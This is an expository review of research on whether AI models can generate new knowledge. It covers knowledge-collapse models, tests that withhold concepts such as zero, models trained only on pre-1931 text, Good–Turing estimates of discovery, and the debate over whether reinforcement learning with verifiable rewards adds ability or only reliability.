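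If an AI system tells her how to fix the bug, she has less reason to investigate it and nothing to post. General knowledge also goes out of date, so it shrinks unless people keep renewing it. In the model, once it falls below a critical level, learning becomes less worthwhile, so people learn less and general knowledge shrinks further. The AI's specific advice eventually becomes useless too, because people no longer understand enough to apply it. Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off than very accurate AI.

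Acemoglu and his colleagues derive a drastic policy from this: a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Deliberately making medical advice less accurate would be hard to defend based on a theoretical model. The supporting evidence is mainly a decline in activity on sites such as Stack Overflow and Wikipedia, which is only suggestive because a programmer who stops posting may still be learning. According to MIT, professions with compulsory training would lose some shared knowledge but not collapse. Collapse would also be less likely if AI systems produced new knowledge, although they would have to produce a great deal to stop the decline.

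## What counts as new knowledge, and tests of whether models produce it

Whether AI systems can produce new knowledge depends partly on what counts as new. If you add two ten-digit numbers chosen at random, almost certainly nobody has written down that calculation before, because there are about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ such pairs. The calculation is new, but it is hardly a discovery, since anyone who can add could have done it.

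A result can also be new to a model but already known to people. If a mathematician proves a theorem a month after a model's knowledge cutoff, and the model later finds the same proof unaided, that is good evidence of the model's ability, though it adds nothing to what people know. Researchers can test for this ability on a large scale because they already know the answers.

### A sum, a borrowed technique and zero

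The ten-digit sum is a new statement in familiar terms, and people can check it with a familiar method. A new method lets people settle questions they couldn't settle before. A new concept goes further, because it lets them ask questions they previously couldn't put into words.

Borrowed techniques are harder to classify. Engineers worked out how many lines a telephone exchange needs if calls arrive at random, and hospitals now use the same mathematics to estimate how many beds an emergency department needs. The first person to do this made a new claim, that patients arrive enough like telephone calls for the method to work, and it could have turned out to be false. The mathematics and the idea of a queue already existed.

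Such transfers can be valuable even though every part is old. *The Value of Not Knowing* (D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of InnoCentive, which offers rewards for solving scientific problems. The study found that scientists were more likely to solve a problem the further it was from their own field. Language models are trained on text from nearly every field, so they should be well placed to find such transfers if they can overcome their difficulty in combining known pieces.

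Zero is a clearer example of a new concept. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) describes how the Babylonians, who counted in sixties, used a mark to distinguish 3,601 from 61. Without the mark, both numbers would have been written as a one followed by a one. In 628 AD the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta treated zero as a number, which the Babylonians had not done. After that, 5 − 5 had an answer, and people could ask what happens when you divide by zero.

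The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept more powerful than the ones they already have. A learner would have to express the new concept in terms of the old ones before considering it as a hypothesis, and if they could do that, the new concept would not be more powerful. If this argument works, humans can't invent such concepts either, so it can't explain why models in particular would fail.

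The psychologist Susan Carey has proposed a way around the problem. Children can recite number words before they can hand over the right number of objects, and the words gain their meaning through use. The Babylonian mark seems to fit this account, since people used it long before anyone defined it as a number.

### Whether models only interpolate

People who say that models only fill gaps in their training data usually leave the boundary of that data vague. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) defines it mathematically. The paper treats training examples as points in space and takes their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For the numbers 2, 5 and 10, the hull is everything from 2 to 10, so reaching 7 is interpolation and reaching 12 is extrapolation.

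According to Kimuya and colleagues, a model can't reliably do a task if the answer lies outside the hull, if the task needs causal reasoning missing from the patterns the model has learned, or if it concerns theories and data that first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff.

The hull works poorly in high dimensions because almost every new case lies outside it. For example, a case might have 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether a proof uses induction or a molecule contains chlorine. If yes is 1 and no is 0, each case is a corner of a 100-dimensional cube.

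The case with every feature has a 1 for each of them. Every other case has a 0 for at least one, so any weighted average of the other cases falls below 1 on at least one feature and can't equal the first case. The same reasoning works for every corner. A combination of features missing from the training data is therefore always outside the hull, however similar it is to combinations that are present. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰, far more than the trillions of words in the largest training collections.

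Much the same happens with measurements that vary continuously. In 2021, the AI researchers Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that models working with high-dimensional data almost always extrapolate, meaning that new inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training data. If they are right, models routinely extrapolate successfully, and being outside the hull doesn't predict failure.

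The result also depends on how you represent the cases as points. The number 12 is outside the range from 2 to 10, but if you describe each number by its last digit, 12 becomes 2 and falls inside. Nobody knows the right way to represent an unfound proof as a point, so nobody can check whether it is inside the hull. The condition about the knowledge cutoff doesn't help either, because any proof that people have yet to find will first appear after the cutoff of every current model. Taken literally, this condition rules out all open conjectures, whatever their proofs require.

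To test their idea, Kimuya and colleagues had a language model write programs that generated readings from an electrical circuit. They gave the model only basic settings in one version and the full experimental procedure in another, then compared the readings from both with measurements from a real circuit. Real voltage and current readings each have their own noise, so the measurements departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms. The generated readings departed from it by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, about the size of a computer's rounding error. When the model had the full procedure, its readings also stayed below 0.3 volts, where the circuit's behaviour is simple, and did not include the behaviour the experiment was about.

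The second fault is more serious, because the model had the information it needed. The tiny departure from Ohm's law probably means only that the program calculated one reading from another without adding separate noise, a shortcut a student might also take. The researchers didn't compare the programs with simulations written by people. Inventing readings for an experiment is also a different task from explaining real results.

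### A model that had never met zero

A more direct test of whether a model can invent a concept is to keep an existing one out of its training data. Zeng and colleagues did this with zero. They generated 10,000 arithmetic problems, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, and trained models to give the answers. No problem included zero as a number or had it as the answer, although the symbol did appear at the end of answers such as 10. They then tested the models on problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

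Their main models had 124 million weights. They pretrained one on web text without digits or mathematical symbols to test whether learning English would help. That text may have included the word "nothing" many times, but it contained no written sums.

None of the models learned to handle zero. Two models with a billion weights each also failed. These two had been trained on ordinary text that mentions zero, so the researchers gave them new symbols for all the digits. The models did not connect the new symbol for zero with what was in that text.

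The models learned quickly once they had some examples of zero. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, the model pretrained on English solved more than 60 per cent of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90 per cent. It needed about half as many examples as a model with no pretraining. Learning English therefore made the concept easier to learn from people's use of it, but did not lead the model to the concept without those examples.

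Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment, leaving out each of the other digits in turn. Models did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, and worst when it was 0 or 9. In base 8, they did worst without 0 or 7. The researchers suggest that a model can treat a missing 4 as something like 3 and 5, whereas digits at the ends of the range have fewer neighbours.

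Whether this supports the claim that models only interpolate depends on what they interpolate between. Zero lies between −1 and 1, which both occur as answers in the training problems. On the number line, 3 − 3 therefore calls for interpolation, yet the models failed. The gap mattered only because of how the models represented the digits, which nobody could have known from the training data alone.

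The failure is weak evidence about leading models, which are far larger. The tested models also had to answer without writing out any working. The test was demanding too, since people took about 2,400 years to get from the origins of zero to Brahmagupta's definition.

### Deducing from axioms and inventing them

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a subtler argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He accepts that models can reason well from given assumptions but denies that they can come up with new ones. His argument relies on a distinction between three kinds of inference. If you know that rain wets the street and that it rained last night, you can deduce that the street was wet. If you notice that the street is wet after every rainy night, you can infer the general rule by induction. If you wake up to a wet street and guess that it rained, you are using abduction, which means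 proposing an explanation for something surprising.

Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that produces new scientific axioms. His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began, hardly any data counted against Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration matches its response to gravity, which is why all objects fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from.

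Einstein instead imagined a person falling from a roof, who would not feel gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of two objects, the floor accelerates toward both, so they seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that the effects of acceleration and gravity are locally the same. This equivalence principle became one of the assumptions on which he built the theory.

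Turning these assumptions into equations took years, partly because Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected nearly correct equations in 1913. They wrongly thought the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Zahavy accepts that a current model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions and find such mistakes. He doubts it could have arrived at the equivalence principle, because it has no experience of falling or being pushed. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

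Einstein's thought experiment may not require physical experience. People can describe it in a few sentences, and the key fact, that everything falls at the same rate, was in print centuries before him. Feeling the floor press against his feet may have helped him think of the box, but a system working from descriptions might have thought of it too.

Zahavy's account of Einstein's motives also weakens the claim that there was nothing to correct. Einstein was troubled because Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, whereas electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy says an AI system searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find a conflict like this. He also says ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap. Models have become much better at such tests, including the later games in which GPT-6 Astra had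 to discover the rules by playing. Zahavy could reply that the games still involve no physical sensation, but that would mean models lack sensation rather than abduction.

Even if Zahavy is right about physics, many open problems don't require new axioms. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture already has the axioms. His argument therefore suggests a limit on creating new theories, which is narrower than the limit in the dependence argument.

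### Models trained only on old text

Zahavy offers no experiment, but his colleague Demis Hassabis has suggested testing whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several groups have since built models that make this kind of test possible in principle. The largest is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes how the model was built and compares it with a "modern twin", a model of the same design trained on recent web text.

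They also tested whether models trained on old text could write programs in Python, a language that appeared decades after 1930. Each model saw a few example programs, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The old-text models did far worse than modern ones but improved slowly as they got bigger. All their correct programs were either single lines or small changes to an example. One model was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, but a model with 100 attempts can also make the right one-character change by luck.

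Python was new to these models, but people could check the answers because they already knew the language. People could also check the answers in a test using relativity, but later text would be much more likely to leak into the training data. Old books often have modern introductions or footnotes, and archives sometimes give the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, contained the fact that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936. The larger version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

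Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights. They removed library stamps, catalogue entries and web addresses from the scanned books. In post-training, Levine and colleagues had used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and converse with it, which they admit influenced its behaviour. TypewriterLM instead learned from answers that contained only words from an old source text, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

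One check for leaks is to measure how much descriptions of historical events surprise the model. The measure is

−log₂ p / b

where p is the probability the model gives to the description and b is its length in bytes, roughly the number of characters. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ scores 1.2. For models trained on old text, events after the cutoff scored higher than earlier ones, as they should if the cutoff worked. The scores of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed fairly flat. But such averages can miss small leaks, and in a test of whether a model can discover relativity, a single modern footnote could give away the answer.

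The attempt closest to Hassabis's suggestion is Michael Hla's GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion weights. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. This version scored 0.58 on a test of that reasoning, and a later version did better. However, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that the standard GPT-1900 had trained on some text from after 1900, and the version that scored 0.58 appears to have been built on that standard model.

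Hindsight can also bias the test itself, because whoever chose those observations knew that they had led to new physics. A physicist in 1900 had many unexplained results to choose from, and the drift in Mercury's orbit looked like evidence for another planet. Explaining why an old theory fails is also a smaller step than proposing its replacement.

Even a clean failure by one of these models would reveal little about whether models can invent, because these ones are weak for other reasons. Luo and colleagues tested several on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. GPT-1900 scored 23.9 per cent, TypewriterLM 27.9 and talkie 35.6. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 51.6. Some of this gap is unfair, since the questions assume modern knowledge. In a separate comparison, removing anachronistic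 questions roughly halved the gap in knowledge between talkie and its modern twin.

Scanning errors cause some of the weakness. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. The amount of training and the size of the model matter too. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. On its knowledge questions, talkie's chat version scored 22.6, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion weights, scored 25.5 and 50.2. But talkie did best when the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, so it may contain more information about its own period than it can produce in its answers.

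### Estimating how much a model could discover

Researchers can ask how many discoveries to expect from a given set of training data, instead of testing whether a model can make one famous discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues propose a theory for predicting this number, based on a method for estimating how much is missing from a sample.

Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species she has seen only once. To estimate the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species, she can imagine removing one sighting from the list at random. There is a 200 in 1,000 chance that its species appears nowhere else on the list, so it would have been new if she had seen it last. The chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is therefore about 0.2. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and they call the probability being estimated the missing mass.

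The same reasoning applies to a model trained on 1,000 documents that each state one fact, if 200 of the facts appear only once. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often facts occur, should assign about 20% of its probability to statements that weren't in those documents. Kalai and Vempala used this to explain why models make things up. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so if a model can't distinguish which unseen statements are more likely to be true, nearly all of that 20% goes to false ones.

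On those assumptions, discovery would be practically impossible. Uzunoglu and colleagues reply that in science some unseen statements are more plausible than others. They call the plausible ones the frontier, and assume that the training data gives each of them a probability between α and β of being true. The remaining unseen statements are almost certainly false. Let μ be the share of documents whose statement appears only once, and ρ the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. Ignoring error terms, the probability D that the model's next statement is a discovery satisfies

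α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ

If μ is 0.2, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and half of the unseen statements fall outside the frontier, the lower limit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 and the upper limit is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The upper limit doesn't account for the half outside the frontier. If only 0.1 of the probability goes to the frontier, and at most half of the statements there are true, D can't be more than 0.05.

Out of 1,000 statements from this model, about 800 would repeat the training data, 100 would be almost certainly false, and 100 would come from the frontier. Between 10 and 50 of the frontier statements would be true, and someone would have to separate them from the 150 to 190 false statements. A model could improve the ratio of true to false statements by making safer guesses, but its discoveries would be more incremental.

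This theory can't yet predict how many discoveries a real model will make, because α and β are hard to estimate. It also assumes that the training documents contain no false statements, though the human record contains many. And it counts a true statement as a discovery if it is new to the model, even if people have known it for years. The theory does make a testable prediction, which is that a model will discover more if more of its training facts appear only once.

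### Materials and DNA sequences

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this prediction with two open models, one with 20 billion weights and one with 12 billion. In the materials task, a model had to give a crystal's exact formula from a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of the crystal's structure that hid its composition. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

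The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0 to 100 per cent, while keeping the number of examples the same. In the other task, models had to find the single edit to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a given level of activity in three types of cell. In this task, an example counted as appearing once if no other training sequence overlapped with it by more than 150 letters.

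In both tasks, both models discovered more as this share rose, whether they had one attempt or 16. Letting a model reason for longer improved its results but did not remove the trend. The trend also held when the researchers kept the number of different element combinations fixed, so more varied training data alone doesn't explain it. False answers became more common too when the test materials came from the same database copy as the training examples, as the theory predicts.

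The trend disappeared when the models went through the same training examples three or five times. The theory also predicts this, because the repetition made the models' probabilities less accurate.

Leaks are unlikely to explain the main result, because the trend was already present before the second round of training, in which the models learned from reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. That model came out in 2026, and its training data could have included the test materials. A more serious limitation is that the materials experiment tests the theory only indirectly, because the experiment counted combinations of elements and the theory is about the number of statements. The researchers also gave credit only for the recorded formula, even if a different material would have met the requirements.

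These results complicate the earlier finding that models recall rare facts badly. Training on many rare examples may prepare a model better for finding new ones than training on a few common examples repeated many times. The examples still had to come from the right field, as models trained only on DNA did much worse on materials. This supports the labour version of the dependence argument.

### Withholding a solution or a whole subject

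Tests on formulas and DNA edits have recorded answers, but a research problem may have several good solutions. Mishra and colleagues gave models the problems from machine-learning papers without the solutions. They accepted any feasible and complete solution, even if it differed from the paper's. By the stricter of two standards, the best model produced such a solution for 74 per cent of one set of problems, and the next best did so for 44 per cent.

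Mishra and colleagues counted a solution as novel if it was valid and differed from the one in the paper. The best model often found such solutions, but another research group might have already published them. The judging model, backed by some manual checks, also only read the solutions without running them, and machine learning methods that sound reasonable often fail in practice.

D'Ambrosio and colleagues withheld a whole topic instead of a solution. They suspected that extensive knowledge of a field biases a model towards the field's standard ideas, so they made models that lacked knowledge of only one topic. The topics were dental hygiene, vaccination and two machine learning techniques. For models with about 1 billion weights, they removed the topic from the training data and trained from scratch. They had to judge how much to remove. Deleting every mention of fluoride, for instance,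 would also have deleted information about its uses outside dentistry, making it harder for the model to rediscover that fluoride protects teeth.

Training larger models from scratch would have cost too much, so D'Ambrosio and colleagues took a model with 7 billion weights and continued the later stage of its training on data that excluded the topic, until it had lost most of its knowledge of that topic. They then tested the models on problems from the excluded topic.

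At both sizes, the ignorant models' ideas scored higher for novelty and usefulness than those of models with ordinary training. Telling an ordinary model to pretend it had never heard of the topic worked less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a mentor, then turned the ideas into concrete proposals, which improved them further. The researchers had to instruct it to keep to the original idea, because it otherwise replaced unusual suggestions with conventional ones.

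This fits poorly with the view that a model's abilities simply grow with what it has read. The study covers only four topics, though, and small models may have so little useful knowledge of a field that they lose little by forgetting it. The mentor's proposals are weaker evidence that ignorance helps, because the mentor knew the field. An idea can also seem new compared with a model's usual answers and still be well known to dentists.

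### Checking ideas against the literature

To find out whether an idea is new to the record, somebody has to search for it there. In 2025, the computer scientists Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI systems. The experts concluded that 24 per cent of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed substantially from it.

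The true share could be higher, because an expert can find a match but can't prove that none exists. Matches are hard to find by wording, since a model can describe an old method in new terms, and another field may have a different name for the same method.

An idea may also be absent from the literature because nobody thought it worth trying, so an audit needs to be paired with a test of whether the idea works. In many fields that means running an experiment. Solutions to well-known open problems are easier to assess, because specialists have already looked for one and agreed that finding it would matter. They do sometimes overlook an old paper, though.

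## Training on outcomes instead of human answers

Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback on whether its own attempts work, which imitation can't provide. Step 3 of the dependence argument, that a learner cannot do better than its source, is harder to defend when the source includes this feedback.

### One training step

If the training problem is an integral, one step of RLVR works like this:

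1. The model writes eight solutions.
2. A checker differentiates each final answer and compares the result with the original function.
3. An answer that passes gets a reward of 1, and one that fails gets 0. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below it.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely.

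The adjustment follows the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is an attempt, p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to it, and Aᵢ is its reward minus the average. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit. If a passing solution contains a pointless detour, or two mistakes that cancel out, training makes those more likely too. This matters less over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in solutions that pass than in solutions that fail.

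Pretraining makes human-written text more likely, whereas this procedure makes the model's own text more likely if it passes the check. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, the model is therefore "no longer bounded by the demonstrator", although the limits of the starting model are much harder to escape.

As with rubrics, the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same reward, and on an open problem every attempt might fail.

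### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind described in 2017, is the best-known case of learning without human examples. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves in human games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and learned only from games against itself.

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero searched through possible continuations, using its neural network to decide which ones to explore. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had selected and the eventual winner of the game. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and nearly five million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It rediscovered opening sequences that people had developed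 over centuries, and later played some variations of its own more often.

So step 3 is false for Go if "source" means what human players know. Step 1, that competence comes from material people made, is nearly false too, because people supplied the rules and the learning program but no examples of good play.

Go suits this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate a game perfectly using only computing time, whereas a chemist has to buy materials and wait for a reaction. Counting the stones and territory at the end of a game also shows with certainty who won.

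Self-play can also start without any skill, which matters for open problems. One side wins every game of Go, even if both play at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. Random text would almost never pass as a proof, so RLVR starts from a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes. Training on human text gets the model to that point, and the question is how far RLVR can take it from there.

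### Ability or reliability

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts has an 86.7 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If training raises its success rate to 60 per cent, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before training.

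A model's average score can also rise while it loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 2 per cent of attempts, and training raises the success rate to 90 per cent on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average first-attempt score rises from 2 to 45 per cent, but average pass@100 falls from 86.7 to 50 per cent.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models tested before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, a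 starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

With that many attempts, a model might reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the school mathematics questions that the models solved on fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The starting model had solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern as mathematics. The researchers concluded that RLVR had made the models more reliable without giving them fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

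They did find that a model could solve more problems after learning from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. DeepSeek-R1 was itself produced by applying reinforcement learning to a much larger starting model, so its solutions were not simply human knowledge passed on. The model's new ability came from a teacher, but that doesn't necessarily support the dependence argument.

### Longer training

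Researchers at the chip company Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 with ProRL, which continued reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a wider range of tasks. They argued that training could add little in mathematics, because the starting models had already had so much training in it, but far more in other areas.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's models question by question. Four of ProRL's developers took part, which makes the unfavourable result more credible. The models had 1.5 billion weights and got between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each question, depending on the test. These are the results for the second version of ProRL on 3,404 questions:

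| Which model solved the question at least once | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither model | 793 |

Of the 48 questions gained, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits ProRL's argument about where training helps. But outside mathematics, training lost more questions than it gained.

Results varied by task, which explains how both sides could find support. On a hard graph-colouring task, where linked points in a network must have different colours, an earlier version of ProRL solved 96 per cent of problems at the first attempt, against 12 per cent for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28 per cent at the first attempt, against 4 per cent for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30 per cent and the starting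 model 40 per cent. On a few other tasks, including a different graph-colouring one, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps. They suspected that 16 attempts per problem were too few, because a correct solution that the model doesn't happen to try can become less likely during training. They continued training from that point with 512 attempts per problem. The average mathematics score rose slightly, from 61.7 to 63.0, after 191 more steps, compared with 62.0 after 535 more steps of the old method.

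### Newer evidence

Several studies from 2026 support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In the training runs described in *What Broke & Why*, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three.

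Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that this share usually falls, but deny that the fall proves training adds nothing. Their argument starts from how quickly pass@k rises as the success rate p rises, which is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

If one of eight attempts succeeds, p is about 1/8. For k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is then about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256. The training also makes the model concentrate on the kinds of solution it already produces most often, and this loss of variety can make it fail on other problems. Most ordinary training is therefore on problems where pass@256 cannot noticeably improve, and it can lower pass@256 on others.

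In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion weights was trained on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the full set 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average first-attempt score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss.

Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the starting model had failed 256 times in a row. The model solved some of them during training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems it could solve before. Part of the gain could be luck, since a model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time on average has about an 8 per cent chance of failing it 256 times in a row. But when the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests also rose above the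 starting model's. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so the model could learn from these problems by making its failed attempts less likely.

A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on a 2025 school competition from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger tests, it matched the starting model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. The method seems to prevent most of the damage from training, but there is little evidence that it adds much ability.

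Experiments with artificial tasks offer stronger evidence of new ability. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gave a model problems whose ordinary step-by-step solutions were too long to fit in the space it had, so it needed a shortcut. The starting model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning kept improving after a simpler method stalled, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems. Because the reward depended only on the final answer, the researchers had to check whether the shortcuts were valid.

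Training on outcomes may also add more new ability when a task requires the model to look things up. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model first has to search for the director's name. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on questions like this, and on others that needed two separate searches. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 new two-step questions, the trained model solved 81, the starting model solved 77, and a version trained to imitate expert searches solved 73.

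After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously solved. If training had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 22 per cent of the time. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation is stronger, because it solved nine of the ten questions that only one of the two methods solved. Imitation sometimes does better, though. Wu and colleagues found that training on example solutions preserved or increased the number of mathematics problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning usually reduced it.

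*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated. RLVR seems mostly to add reliability in subjects where the starting model already succeeds sometimes, such as school mathematics. It can add more than reliability on tasks where that model almost never succeeds, if training gives it some way to begin. Nearly all these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, so the results may be weak evidence about the much larger models that companies have trained for longer.

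### When the starting odds are one in a billion

The claim that RLVR only brings out what a model could already do is almost impossible to refute if taken literally. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so it has some chance of writing any proof that fits within its length limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would produce the right solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Their claim is about realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

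If a model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, it needs about 690 million attempts for an even chance of success. With 1,000 attempts, its chance is one in a million. Training that raised its success rate to 1 per cent would only make a solution it could already produce more likely, but anyone using the model would see this as a new ability.

Training can have an effect this large by making a model more reliable at each step of a solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that long problems are hard because the chances of getting each step right multiply. If a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, its chance of completing the solution is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the chance becomes 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent, even though the model has learned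 no new kind of step.

The best reason to think that greater reliability could matter for open problems is that a long proof may consist of steps a model can already take individually. But if a 30-step proof needs one idea that the model almost never has, practising the other 29 steps will not help much.

A model that never succeeds also needs some other signal to learn from at first. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model with 4 billion weights on programming puzzles that it had never solved completely. The researchers first rewarded it for the share of tests that each program passed. Once it occasionally passed them all, they rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Then it suddenly found the key strategy, and eventually solved nearly every puzzle. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language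 Models* (2026) likewise found that training could teach behaviour the starting model almost never showed, provided the reward was correct and frequent enough.

### Searching with a verifier

A verifier is also useful after training. If a model is right on 2 per cent of attempts, someone with a reliable verifier can run it 100 times and keep any answer that passes. Without one, they would have to pick out the correct answers from about 98 wrong ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training that removes these rare solutions can make a model worse for this kind of search even as its first-attempt score improves.

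AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches by improving earlier attempts. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program to score the results. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt and uses a language model to revise them. It then runs the new versions, scores them and stores the promising ones for later prompts. The language model's weights stay the same, so all the progress is in the stored programs.

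*Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the developers' summary of AlphaEvolve's results, which include a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, a simpler circuit for Google's chips and faster training for the language model behind AlphaEvolve. The system also found new algorithms in mathematics and computer science and proved them correct. One multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, whereas applying a well-known method from 1969 twice takes 49.

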